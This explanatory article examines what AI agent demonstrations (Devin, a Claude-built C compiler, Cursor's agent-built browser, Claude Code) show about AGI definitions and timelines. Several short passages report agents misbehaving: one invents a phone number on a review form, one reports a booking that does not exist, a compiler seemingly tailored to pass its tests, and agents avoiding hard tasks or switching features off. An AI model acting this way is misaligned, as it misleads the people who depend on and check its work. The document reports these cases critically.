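# What demonstrations of AI agents show about general intelligence and AGI timelines

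## What an agent demonstration is and what it can show

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or other programs. In 2025 and 2026 AI companies and independent researchers published many demonstrations of agents building software, proving theorems and running experiments. Some observers take these as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, is close or already here. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 with a video in which the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. The company's president, Greg Brockman, who personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome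 to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Fried added that it was not yet clear how well Astra could do such work in the real world without critical errors.

Whether the video supports Brockman's conclusion depends on how often the system could repeat what it did, how much people helped, and what he means by "AGI".

### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text or images and produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and feeds the results back. Many scaffolds also add memory and automatic retries.

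Suppose an agent has to fix a website that lets people log in with an empty password, a sample task from Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The scaffold gives the model a description of the fault and a list of tools. The model first outputs a request to read the login code, so the scaffold opens the file and adds its text to the model's input. The model then outputs an edit and a request to run the tests. One test fails because the code now rejects an empty password but still accepts a missing one. The scaffold adds the error message to the model's input, the model outputs a second edit, the tests pass and the loop ends. A person chose the task and wrote the tests, but nobody intervened during the run.

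The scaffold can greatly affect the result. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. On the harder questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds when runs hit by a software defect were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. The plainest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the gap. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results went against that prediction.

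A more recent example is GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. The model scored 99.9% in a set-up that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7% in the standard set-up, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. A demonstration therefore always shows what a model can do within a particular scaffold, and viewers who don't know the scaffold can't be sure how much of the success is due to the model.

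### Demonstrations, benchmarks and records of use

A demonstration is a chosen example of success, shown without a full record of the failures. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score includes failures. A record of use covers what happened when people gave an agent their own work over some period, including the dull and badly specified requests that a demonstration would leave out.

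Benchmarks are the more disciplined of these, but they also have problems. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the success rate on a first attempt, often from a single run, and rarely say how many runs they used. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what agents can do. Scores can be inflated because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on. They can also be too low, because an agent that could do the work may be stopped by a CAPTCHA or a usage limit.

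Their remedy is to run a few long, real tasks, read the logs closely, and record every human intervention. In the first task, they had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where certain credentials were stored. This is still a sample of one, but unlike with a launch video, the reader learns what went wrong.

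Records of use reveal faults that the other two do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites reliance on outdated information as one problem that may appear only in real use, and describes systematic tests of agent reliability as limited and unstandardised. However, records of use come late, and companies hold most of them.

### Three meanings of general intelligence

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires both breadth across paid work and the autonomy to do it without step-by-step direction. A video of an agent handling a contract and a booking on its own is mainly evidence of autonomy. It covers only a few of the many tasks in the economy, and completing a task once doesn't show that the agent outperforms the people who do it for a living.

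A different approach compares AI with the breadth of a human mind. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and the level of each. They borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results, and divide intelligence into ten parts worth 10% each:

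- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. Much stronger models have come out since, so the 57% doesn't describe current models. The equal weights are also a choice, as the paper acknowledges, and a system could score 90% and still be unable to learn anything lasting from experience.

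The paper's warning about demonstrations has held up better than its scores. Strength in one ability can mask weakness in another. For example, an agent that loads an entire codebase into its input can seem to know the project, though it retains nothing afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say that mistaking them for real breadth leads to wrong estimates of when AGI will arrive. Whether this objection matters depends on how AGI is defined. If the definition is based on paid work, a workaround that gets the job done counts, at least until a task needs weeks of accumulated context. The breadth definition leaves unclear whether performance in response to prompts is enough, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, and it does not test the autonomous agency that agent videos display.

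General intelligence can also mean the ability to learn new skills efficiently, an idea from the AI researcher François Chollet on which ARC-AGI-3 is based. On this view, a system is more intelligent the less experience it needs to learn something new. Skill at a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence, however impressive the task, because it could come from practice.

The same video can be decent evidence of AGI under one definition and nearly irrelevant under another, and people who use the term do not always say which one they mean. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the Astra launch.

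### What a timeline is

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some stated step towards it, will arrive. A full forecast is a probability distribution, such as a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2033 and 90% by 2060, though forecasters often give only a single year. Two people can share a median of 2033 and still disagree sharply about the chance by 2028, which may be the date that matters for a decision. In its Charter, OpenAI uses part of such a forecast, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", as a typical condition for joining a rival's safety-conscious project instead of competing with it.

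A timeline also depends on the definition of AGI it uses. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd describes a Google DeepMind scale on which "competent AGI" beats the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks and "expert AGI" beats 90% of skilled people. The 2025 update of that scale placed existing systems below the competent level, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. Brockman's belief that AGI is already here may reflect a less demanding definition rather than a different view of what the models can do.

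### One success and repeated success

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Two measures describe what happens over *k* attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds

pass^k = *p*^k, the chance that every attempt succeeds

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one flawless recording in ten takes (1 − 0.7^10), but only a 2.7% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.3^3). *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. It also has a 97% chance of at least one success, but in only three tries, and a 34.3% chance of succeeding in all three. A viewer who sees one clean recording without knowing how many takes were made cannot tell which of these agents produced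 it.

The right measure depends on how much harm a failure does. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because a customer whose booking goes wrong isn't helped by success on other attempts. Pass@k is the right measure when there is an easy and trustworthy way to check the results. For example, if a program can discard wrong proofs, one correct proof in a thousand attempts is useful. A single correct output proves that the system can do the task under some conditions, which is important if people had thought the task was out of reach, so El Filali and Bedar go too far when they write that it "proves nothing". But it doesn't show whether the system will succeed next time. Succeeding repeatedly is only one part of reliability, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a study from Princeton, divides into twelve metrics.

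The independence assumption may not hold. For example, the 30% agent might always succeed when a booking site shows its old layout, which happens on three days in ten, and always fail when it shows the new one. Ten takes filmed on one day would then have a 30% chance of including at least one success, instead of 97%, and the chance of three successes in a row would also be 30%, instead of 2.7%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general result that when attempts share hidden conditions, the true pass^k is at least as high as the simple formula implies. A large gap between the formula and the measured rate is a reason to look for such shared conditions.

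Nobody knows *p* exactly, and estimating it can introduce a smaller error. If an agent succeeds in three runs out of ten, putting 0.3 into the formula gives a pass@3 of 65.7%. A better method is to count how many of the 120 possible groups of three runs include at least one success. There are 85, which gives 70.8%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that the shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. For pass^3, only one of the 120 groups contains three successes, which gives 0.8%, while the shortcut gives 2.7%. A single published recording doesn't provide enough runs for either calculation.

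### How far a demonstration should move a belief

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader sees a 30% chance of AGI, on some stated definition, arriving within five years. The reader also thinks that a certain kind of impressive demonstration has a 90% chance of appearing if AGI is that near and a 60% chance if it is not. Out of 100 equally likely cases, AGI is near in 30, and the demonstration appears in 27 of those. It also appears in 42 of the other 70. AGI is therefore near in 27 of the 69 cases where the demonstration appears, so seeing it should raise the reader's estimate from 30% to about 39%.

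To update, the reader multiplies the odds on "near" by the ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. How impressive the video looks matters only if it changes that ratio. If the reader had expected the demonstration almost regardless, with a probability of 97% if "near" is true and 95% if it is false, the belief would rise only from 30% to 30.4%. With the original numbers, if the demonstration had failed to appear, the belief should have dropped to about 10%.

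Most disagreement over a demonstration is about the second probability, the chance of seeing it if AGI is still far off. Publishing only selected attempts raises this probability. Suppose an agent would succeed at some task 60% of the time if AGI were near and 10% of the time if it were not. If a company announces one live attempt in advance and it works, the ratio of the two probabilities is six, and a 30% belief that AGI is near rises to 72%. If the company instead films twenty takes and publishes the best, the footage could be identical, but the belief rises only to about 33%. At least one success in twenty takes is almost certain if AGI is near, but it has an 88% chance even if AGI is not.

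Other features of a demonstration can weaken it in the same way, by making a good result likely whether or not the ability behind it is general or dependable. The usual ones, with selection at the head, are these:

- Selected runs. The audience sees the successes and never learns how many attempts there were.
- Hidden human help. Someone restarts a stuck agent, supplies a hint or quietly fixes a file. Kapoor and colleagues found that human intervention often decides whether a long run succeeds, and that without careful notes a headline result can overstate how much the agent did alone.
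- Easy or familiar tasks. The task may look harder than it is, or closely resemble something in the training data, or have a solution that the agent can find online. Rewording the task or swapping in a similar one is a cheap test for this.
- Weak checking. An agent's closing message may report a booked flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, which is why Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. Even a real outcome can hide faults. The agent that published the iPhone app had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, a detail that came out when the researchers went through the logs.
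- Unstated cost. Reported costs for long agent runs range from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clean relation to difficulty. The app cost about $1,000, of which writing the software took $25. Nearly all the rest went on the agent checking, over and over, whether Apple had finished its review.

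## Devin, a C compiler and a web browser: software demonstrations that outsiders checked

Software demonstrations are easier to check than most, because anyone who has the program can run it. Outsiders have checked three famous ones: Devin, an agent that the start-up Cognition launched in March 2024; a C compiler written by a team of Claude agents at Anthropic in February 2026; and a web browser written by agents at the coding company Cursor in January 2026. The outsiders found real ability in all three, but the headline claims for Devin and the browser had greatly overstated it.

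### Devin

Cognition presented Devin, an agent with a command line, a code editor and a browser, as "the first AI software engineer". Wu (2024) wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that it could carry out engineering tasks involving thousands of decisions and learn to use unfamiliar technologies. In one of the short demonstration videos, Devin took a job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, got a computer vision model running and wrote a report on the results.

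Wu also gave Devin's score on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real faults and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of the problem and the project's code as it stood at the time, and succeeds if its changes pass tests that it hasn't seen. Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues it was given, against 1.96% for the best earlier system. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) gives the count as 79 of 570 randomly chosen issues, with 45 minutes for each and no human input during a run. Devin had some advantage in the comparison because it could explore the whole project and run code, while the earlier system was a language model working from files that a search program had picked. The result was still a real advance, and Cognition published Devin's edits so that others could test them. But Devin failed on about six issues out of seven, a failure rate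 that the videos gave no sign of.

The software developer Carl Brown published a rebuttal of the Upwork video, arguing that Cognition had misrepresented what Devin did. ITPro reported that Brown did the job by hand in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours on it and failed.

In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) of the AI lab Answer.AI describe a fuller test, using 20 tasks from their own work. The first two went well. Devin copied data from a Notion database into Google Sheets in about an hour, with a few minutes of human attention, and built a tracker for the positions of Jupiter and Saturn from instructions Whitaker sent by phone. Videos of these two tasks alone could have been impressive, but of the other 18 tasks, one succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive. Even the one success, a set of notes on building a chat bot, contained code that wasn't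 quite right.

Some failed attempts took more time than success would have saved. Devin spent over a day trying to do something that the hosting service Railway doesn't support. One team member worked through Devin's attempts at a feature for several hours, then gave up and wrote it in 90 minutes. The team also couldn't predict which tasks Devin could do, so they couldn't give it only the suitable ones.

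With only twenty tasks, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 3% and 38%. Several tasks also involved nbdev, a programming tool that Answer.AI relies on and most companies don't, which may have made the trial unusually hard. But these tasks also test Wu's claim about unfamiliar technologies most directly, and Devin couldn't manage the basic nbdev set-up even with the documentation. For anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, that failure matters more than the planet tracker. A smaller trial at the company Liquid AI, described in *Testing Devin* (2024), went about as badly. Devin fully completed only the simplest of ten tasks and partly completed one other, at a cost of $212.

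Devin has improved a great deal since. Cognition reports in *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) that users merged 67% of the code changes Devin proposed, up from 34% a year earlier. Users decide which jobs to give Devin, so part of the rise may come from people learning what to ask for. Cognition says Devin is best suited to work with clear requirements and a checkable result that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It acknowledges that Devin can't take an ambiguous project from start to finish and usually does worse if the user adds instructions midway. By April 2026 the product also included a command-line agent that keeps working after the user closes the laptop, according to Product Hunt's *Devin by Cognition*. Devin now does a lot of useful work, though in a narrower range of jobs than the title "software engineer" implied.

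### The C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch that could compile Linux. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of Rust code. The compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

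The scaffold was simple, with no agent in charge of the others. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment without internet access. It reserved a task by writing a text file to a shared folder, did the work and merged its changes with the other agents' changes. A new session then started.

Carlini left individual decisions to the agents, and most of the human effort went into the tests and other feedback that the agents worked from. Carlini found high-quality test suites, wrote checking programs, watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Late in the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, Carlini added stricter automatic checks on each change.

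Carlini's biggest intervention came when the agents reached Linux. Until then, each agent could work on a different one of the hundreds of failing tests. Compiling Linux is one giant task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them moving again with GCC, the established open-source C compiler. A new script compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the result worked, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it didn't, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the fault down. Different agents could then fix different bugs in different files. This solution worked because a trustworthy C compiler already existed, and a new kind of program would have no such equivalent to check against.

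Carlini also published a list of defects. The compiler uses GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so the demonstration video used GCC's. The compiler produces programs that run less efficiently than those GCC produces with every optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded.

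Readers found more problems, and the first issue on the public repository was titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the simplest program that beginners write. In *Fix #1*, figitaki (2026) traced the fault to a fixed list of folders in the compiler's code. The list covered GCC versions 10 to 14, so the compiler couldn't find the files it needed on newer Linux systems with version 15. The proposed repair added versions 15 and 16, which would only postpone the problem.

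Tests with randomly generated programs revealed a more serious weakness. Regehr (2026), a specialist in compiler testing, discusses results from two tools that generate such programs, Csmith and YARPGen. Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. A mistranslation is worse than a refusal to compile, because the user gets a program that runs but does the wrong thing. These tools are designed to expose compiler faults, so ordinary code should fail less often. Still, both failure rates are well above the roughly 1% on the test suites that the agents had worked with.

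Chris Lattner, who built the widely used Clang compiler, read the code and came to a similar view. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) calls the compiler a real milestone for AI and competent textbook work that a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. But several design choices seemed intended to pass the tests, and Lattner doubted that the compiler would work well beyond them. Lattner also saw nothing new in the design. The training data included GCC and LLVM, the project that Clang belongs to, and the agents had in effect translated large parts of both into Rust.

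Anyone who defines AGI by paid work can set this last point aside, since most paid programming reuses known techniques. It matters much more to those who define intelligence as efficient learning, because few programs are as thoroughly documented as C compilers.

The compiler is still the strongest of the three demonstrations, partly because Carlini had tried the same project on earlier models and reported the results, including the failures. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project. Opus 4.6 then produced one that compiled Linux. Carlini had not expected to reach this point so early in 2026. By March 1, after the announcement, a bot belonging to another company, Blitzy, was adding features to its own copy of the code.

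### The web browser

On January 14, 2026, Cursor announced that its agents had spent close to a week "building a web browser from scratch". Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the browser had over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that it had more than three million and that it "kind of works". He also listed a custom engine for running JavaScript, the language behind most interactive web pages. His post drew over 6 million views, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, and programmers including pavlov criticized it in detail on the forum Hacker News.

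Lin's first swarm had no hierarchy, and 20 agents waiting on each other got through about as much work as two or three. The agents also avoided difficult tasks. In the version that built the browser, "planner" agents divided up the work, "worker" agents carried it out, and a "judge" agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak and that nobody could steer a run once it had started (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). People at Cursor chose the goal, wrote the instructions, supplied the official web standards and gave the agents reference images to compare their pages with.

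Two days after the announcement, a programmer tried to build the published code and got 34 errors. embedding-shapes (2026) reports in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. Cursor had not provided build instructions or identified a working version. embedding-shapes noted that Lin's post never claimed the browser worked, although it would easily give readers that impression.

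Lin said the swarm tolerated small errors on purpose, because requiring every change to compile would have held up thousands of agents, and the agents usually repaired such errors within a few changes. This is plausible. At its peak the swarm saved about 1,000 versions an hour, so 100 versions could cover as little as six minutes of work, and some commenters on the Hacker News thread believed the code had compiled shortly before the announcement. But Cursor chose when to publish and could have picked a version that ran.

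A version that compiled appeared on January 16, but embedding-shapes suspected from the change history that people had made the final repairs by hand. Three days later, Willison (2026) reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note with the same title as Lin's post, that following Cursor's new instructions had produced a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison was impressed, and took the glitches as a sign that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

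The claim that the browser was built "from scratch" was harder to defend. The code used parts of Servo, an existing open-source browser engine, and a library called Taffy for two of the main methods of laying out a page. It also contained a JavaScript parser that Lin had written earlier as a personal project. The blogger Stefan Todoran, quoted by Software Improvement Group, pointed out that the agents' planning documents used Servo and Google's Chromium as guides. The custom JavaScript engine was unfinished, and one of the agents had switched JavaScript off. Lin replied that the agents had built many substantial components themselves and that the browser was more than a wrapper for Servo. The agents had chosen nearly all the outside libraries, and Lin's instructions hadn't specified which parts they had to write.

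embedding-shapes then built a rival. Working with a single agent for three days, they produced a browser of 20,000 lines that used no outside Rust libraries, though it did rely on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found that it displayed a real website well, with one image missing. Cursor's browser had about 1.6 million lines by then. The rival had a skilled person guiding it throughout, so it is weaker evidence of autonomy. But it does show that the size of Cursor's codebase said little about how hard the job was.

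The same goes for the length of the run. Bill Chen, an engineer at OpenAI, whose GPT-5.2 model powered the project, told Goldman that the longer the tasks a system can finish on its own without losing track of the goal, the more intelligent and general it is likely to be. That may be right for completed tasks, but a system can run for a week without making a week's worth of progress. Cursor later used the same swarm design on another project, with a newer model, Grok 4.5. In its first two hours, the swarm saved 68,000 changes, about 70 times as many as an improved design did, but most seem to have been wasted. The agents were overwriting and duplicating each other's work so badly that Cursor paused the run.

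Lin makes that comparison in a July 2026 post, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, and concedes that the browser "fell far short of polished software". By then Cursor was selling the approach as well as researching it. Its customers can run many agents in parallel, and SpaceX has bought the company behind Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

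The browser changed at least one forecast. Early in January, Willison predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. After trying Cursor's browser, Willison wrote that this date might be three years too late. After also seeing the rival browser, Willison went further and predicted that a small team would build a production-grade one by 2029. Both predictions are about one kind of software, and the browsers are not evidence for much beyond that.

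### Why a public repository is better evidence than a video

A public repository lets outsiders test a program on their own inputs, whereas a video shows only the inputs its makers chose. Outsiders' inputs exposed the compiler's mistranslations. A repository also shows which outside libraries a program uses and how it changed over time. Everyone benefits even if only a few people check. Most of the 6 million views of Truell's post came from people who would never compile a browser, but embedding-shapes tried to, and Cursor had working code online within days. The Upwork video was harder to check, and Brown had to redo the job to find out what was wrong with it.

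A company that publishes its code also risks strangers finding that it doesn't work. If the code does work on their machines, that is stronger evidence than an attractive video, which the company could make whether or not the program worked well.

A repository contains the finished program and its history, but usually not the instructions people gave the agents, the runs they abandoned or a reliable account of who fixed what. These gaps led to the dispute over the browser's final repairs. Carlini's post fills some of them for the compiler, but readers have to take his word for it.

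### What a ready-made test suite contributes

Willison qualified his forecast about browsers by noting that they have public conformance suites, which are large sets of tests for whether a browser follows the web standards. He called these suites "the cheat code". A good test suite defines the goal exactly, shows an agent what is still wrong, and shows when a new change breaks something old. It also breaks a huge job into hundreds of small ones. Writing a C compiler is much easier with such a suite than without one.

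Tests and repeated tries can greatly improve an agent's chance of writing a correct program. Suppose a program takes 20 steps and an agent gets each step right 90% of the time. With one try per step and no tests, the whole program is correct only 12% of the time (0.9^20). If tests catch every mistake and the agent gets up to three independent tries at each step, the chance of getting a step right rises to 99.9%, and the chance of a correct program to 98%. If each mistake has a one in ten chance of slipping past the tests, the chance of a correct program drops to 79%, and the faulty programs look just like the good ones. This is why Carlini thought the tests had to be nearly perfect. In mathematics, software that checks formal proofs can serve the same purpose.

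Devin's success rate on SWE-bench rose from 13.86% to 23% when Cognition gave it the final tests along with each problem's description. The 23% figure comes from only 100 issues, and part of the gain came from information that Devin couldn't have worked out otherwise. One test, for example, required an error message whose exact wording wasn't in the description.

Agents can also fit their work to the tests too closely, as Lattner suspected of the compiler. One remedy is to hide the tests, as Cursor did in July 2026 with an improved swarm. It asked the agents to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. They had no internet access and no copy of SQLite, its source code or its tests. Cursor then graded their work on a suite of millions of database queries they had not been told about. After four hours, four versions of the swarm using different models scored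 between 73% and 85%, and all four later reached 100%. The cost ranged from $1,339 to $10,565.

This is much better evidence than the browser was, because the agents couldn't tailor their work to the test, but it still has weaknesses. SQLite's code and tests have been public for years, so the models may have learned from them in training. Cursor had also wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol but left it out after its runs spiralled out of control, and said it had no time to adapt the instructions to a new model. The only codebase Lin published comes from an additional run in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked alone, which Cursor had graded only informally.

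## Claude Code and the claim that general intelligence has arrived

Cognition, Anthropic and Cursor each chose what their agents would build. In the winter of 2025–26, many programmers used coding agents for their own work, and some who had dismissed the tools a year earlier stopped writing code by hand. By the end of February, a venture capital firm and a much-debated post on the forum LessWrong had announced that AGI was here.

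### How programmers changed their minds

Most of the excitement was about Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. It runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and lets a Claude model read an entire codebase, edit files, run programs and keep working for hours. In November 2025 Anthropic released a new model for it, Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI released competing models around the same time. Willison (2026) thought the models had improved only incrementally, but enough to cross "an invisible capability line", so that they could suddenly handle many harder coding problems.

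In *AI tribalism*, Lawson (2026) recalls thinking a year earlier that language models were amusing toys, unsuitable for real software development. By January 2026, Claude Code was writing about 90% of Lawson's code. It still made silly mistakes, but a second AI tool caught bugs that Lawson would never have thought of, and Claude then fixed them. *November Inflection* (2026) is by someone who had programmed for almost four decades and wrote their last line of code by hand in late 2025. In Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents*, a programmer who had given up coding in 2023 describes connecting a personal productivity tool to Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and other services. Most of the work took a weekend, and the programmer didn't need to look at the code.

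Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*, reports that Spotify's co-chief executive told investors in February that its best developers hadn't written a line of code since December. In an essay that went viral the same week, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, claimed that models could now handle the whole development cycle alone. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype" and pointed out that Shumer had given no data on whether the resulting apps were free of errors.

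A sceptic's change of mind is better evidence than a launch video, because people like Lawson had seen what the older tools could do and thought they weren't good enough. But programmers who tried Claude Code and were unimpressed had less reason to write about it. The timing may also have been partly unrelated to the models. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios for the article *Anthropic's "infinite vibe coding machine"* that the improvement was noticeable but not huge. She thought the real catalyst was the winter holiday, which gave people time to set up Claude Code and play with it.

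### An hour against a year

The best-known report came from Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google. Dogan wrote on X in early January that Google had been trying since the previous year to build "distributed agent orchestrators", systems that coordinate many AI agents. According to Dogan, Claude Code "generated what we built last year in an hour" from a three-paragraph description of the problem.

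Dogan's own caveats make the comparison much less dramatic. In the posts that Willison (2026) quotes, Dogan calls the result a toy version, built on existing ideas and still in need of work. The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026) adds that Google had already built several versions of the system, and that Dogan had prompted Claude Code with the best surviving ideas. Google had spent much of the year exploring approaches that people couldn't agree on. Its engineers had already found out which designs were worth implementing when Claude Code spent an hour implementing one.

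The speed is still striking, and Dogan had little reason to flatter a competitor's product. A team that can get a rough working version in an hour can try out ideas it would otherwise only argue about. But this was one result, from a user with years of experience of the problem. Dogan advised sceptics to test agents in a field where the sceptics are already experts and can judge the output. That is sensible, although experts are also better at describing the problem and noticing when the agent goes wrong.

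### The arguments that AGI is here

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital made the fullest case that AGI has arrived in a January 2026 essay, *2026: This is AGI*. The essay defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". A person who can do this has some basic knowledge, can reason about it, and can iterate, meaning try something, see what went wrong and try again. Language models got their knowledge from pre-training on huge amounts of text, which made ChatGPT possible in 2022. They got better at reasoning in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 began to work through problems at length before answering. Iteration came with Claude Code and other coding agents, which Sequoia thought had crossed a threshold in the previous few weeks. Sequoia concluded that, with all three abilities, agents that work for long periods are "functionally AGI".

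In Sequoia's main example, a founder asks an agent to find someone to lead relations with software developers. The agent starts with job titles on LinkedIn, finds that they don't show who is good, and switches to conference talks on YouTube. It checks which speakers have a lively following on Twitter, then looks for those who have been posting less, since they may be losing interest in their current job. After 31 minutes it has one candidate and a draft email.

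Sequoia names neither the founder nor the agent, and the story ends before the candidate replies. An agent that picked the wrong person could have left an equally persuasive record of its steps.

Sequoia's argument depends on the premise about iteration, because models already had knowledge and reasoning in 2024 and Sequoia doesn't claim that AGI arrived then. Iteration only helps if the agent can tell a bad attempt from a good one. A coding agent can run tests, but the recruiting agent had no comparable way to find out that someone who had stopped posting was just busy. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because even if everyone who can figure things out has knowledge, reasoning and iteration, a system with some of each may still fail at most of what people figure out. Sequoia concedes that agents lose context and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach. It writes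 that they can work autonomously for hours, as people do, but later puts the time they can work reliably at about 30 minutes.

The LessWrong post *AGI is Here* makes a more modest claim. Its author, whom commenters call Gordon, had used the new models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 for about two weeks. Gordon says AGI must be able to think, plan, achieve goals and "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". He concedes that these models lack much of what people usually expect from AGI, including continual learning and a robot body, but calls them "minimum viable AGI", just general enough to deserve the name.

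The last criterion matters most, because a system that only wrote code could meet the others. It depends heavily on the word "attempt". In 2025 Devin meaningfully attempted all 20 tasks that Answer.AI gave it and succeeded at three. Gordon says these are roughly the criteria he would have given in 2018. This is a reasonable way to avoid making the criteria stricter as AI improves, but he wrote them in 2026, after seeing what the models could do.

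Gordon attributes some of the remaining failures to scaffolds. Claude can't make a peanut butter sandwich, but Gordon thinks it could with a few weeks' work and some advances in robotics. Commenters raised gaps that seem harder to close. One wrote that the models are much less competent outside coding. Another had watched the earlier Opus 4 get confused whenever a task went beyond what it knew, and would bet against Opus 4.6 being good enough outside code and mathematics. A third thought continual learning needed a change in how the models are built, which might take six months or six years. Someone else replied that agents' own notes might already provide a weak form of it. Gordon later said the post wasn't meant as a rigorous argument about what counts as AGI.

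Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made the narrowest claim. Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) quotes her telling CNBC that "by some definitions" AI had already surpassed human capability. This is hard to dispute, because some definitions are very easy to meet. As an example, she said Claude could write code about as well as many of Anthropic's engineers. She added that Claude still couldn't do many things that people can, and that the idea of AGI was outdated.

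None of the three shows that AI meets OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Sequoia comes closest to trying by listing agents that customers can already "hire" in law, medicine, recruiting and other fields, but it doesn't compare them with the people who do those jobs. Under the definition based on the breadth of a human mind, the lack of continual learning is a serious gap. Sequoia says scaffolds get around the models' memory limits, but Hendrycks and colleagues warned against mistaking this kind of workaround for real breadth.

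"Figuring things out" sounds most like Chollet's definition, the ability to learn new skills efficiently. But programming and recruiting are familiar, well-documented activities, so success at them is weak evidence of how quickly an agent would learn something new.

Sequoia and Anthropic also have money at stake. Sequoia invests in start-ups, and in its essay it urges founders to build businesses on agents. It openly states its position ("We are investors") and gives that as the reason for choosing a practical definition of AGI over a technical one. Sequoia can say that AGI has arrived because this definition is loose, though its financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

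### Why code may be a special case

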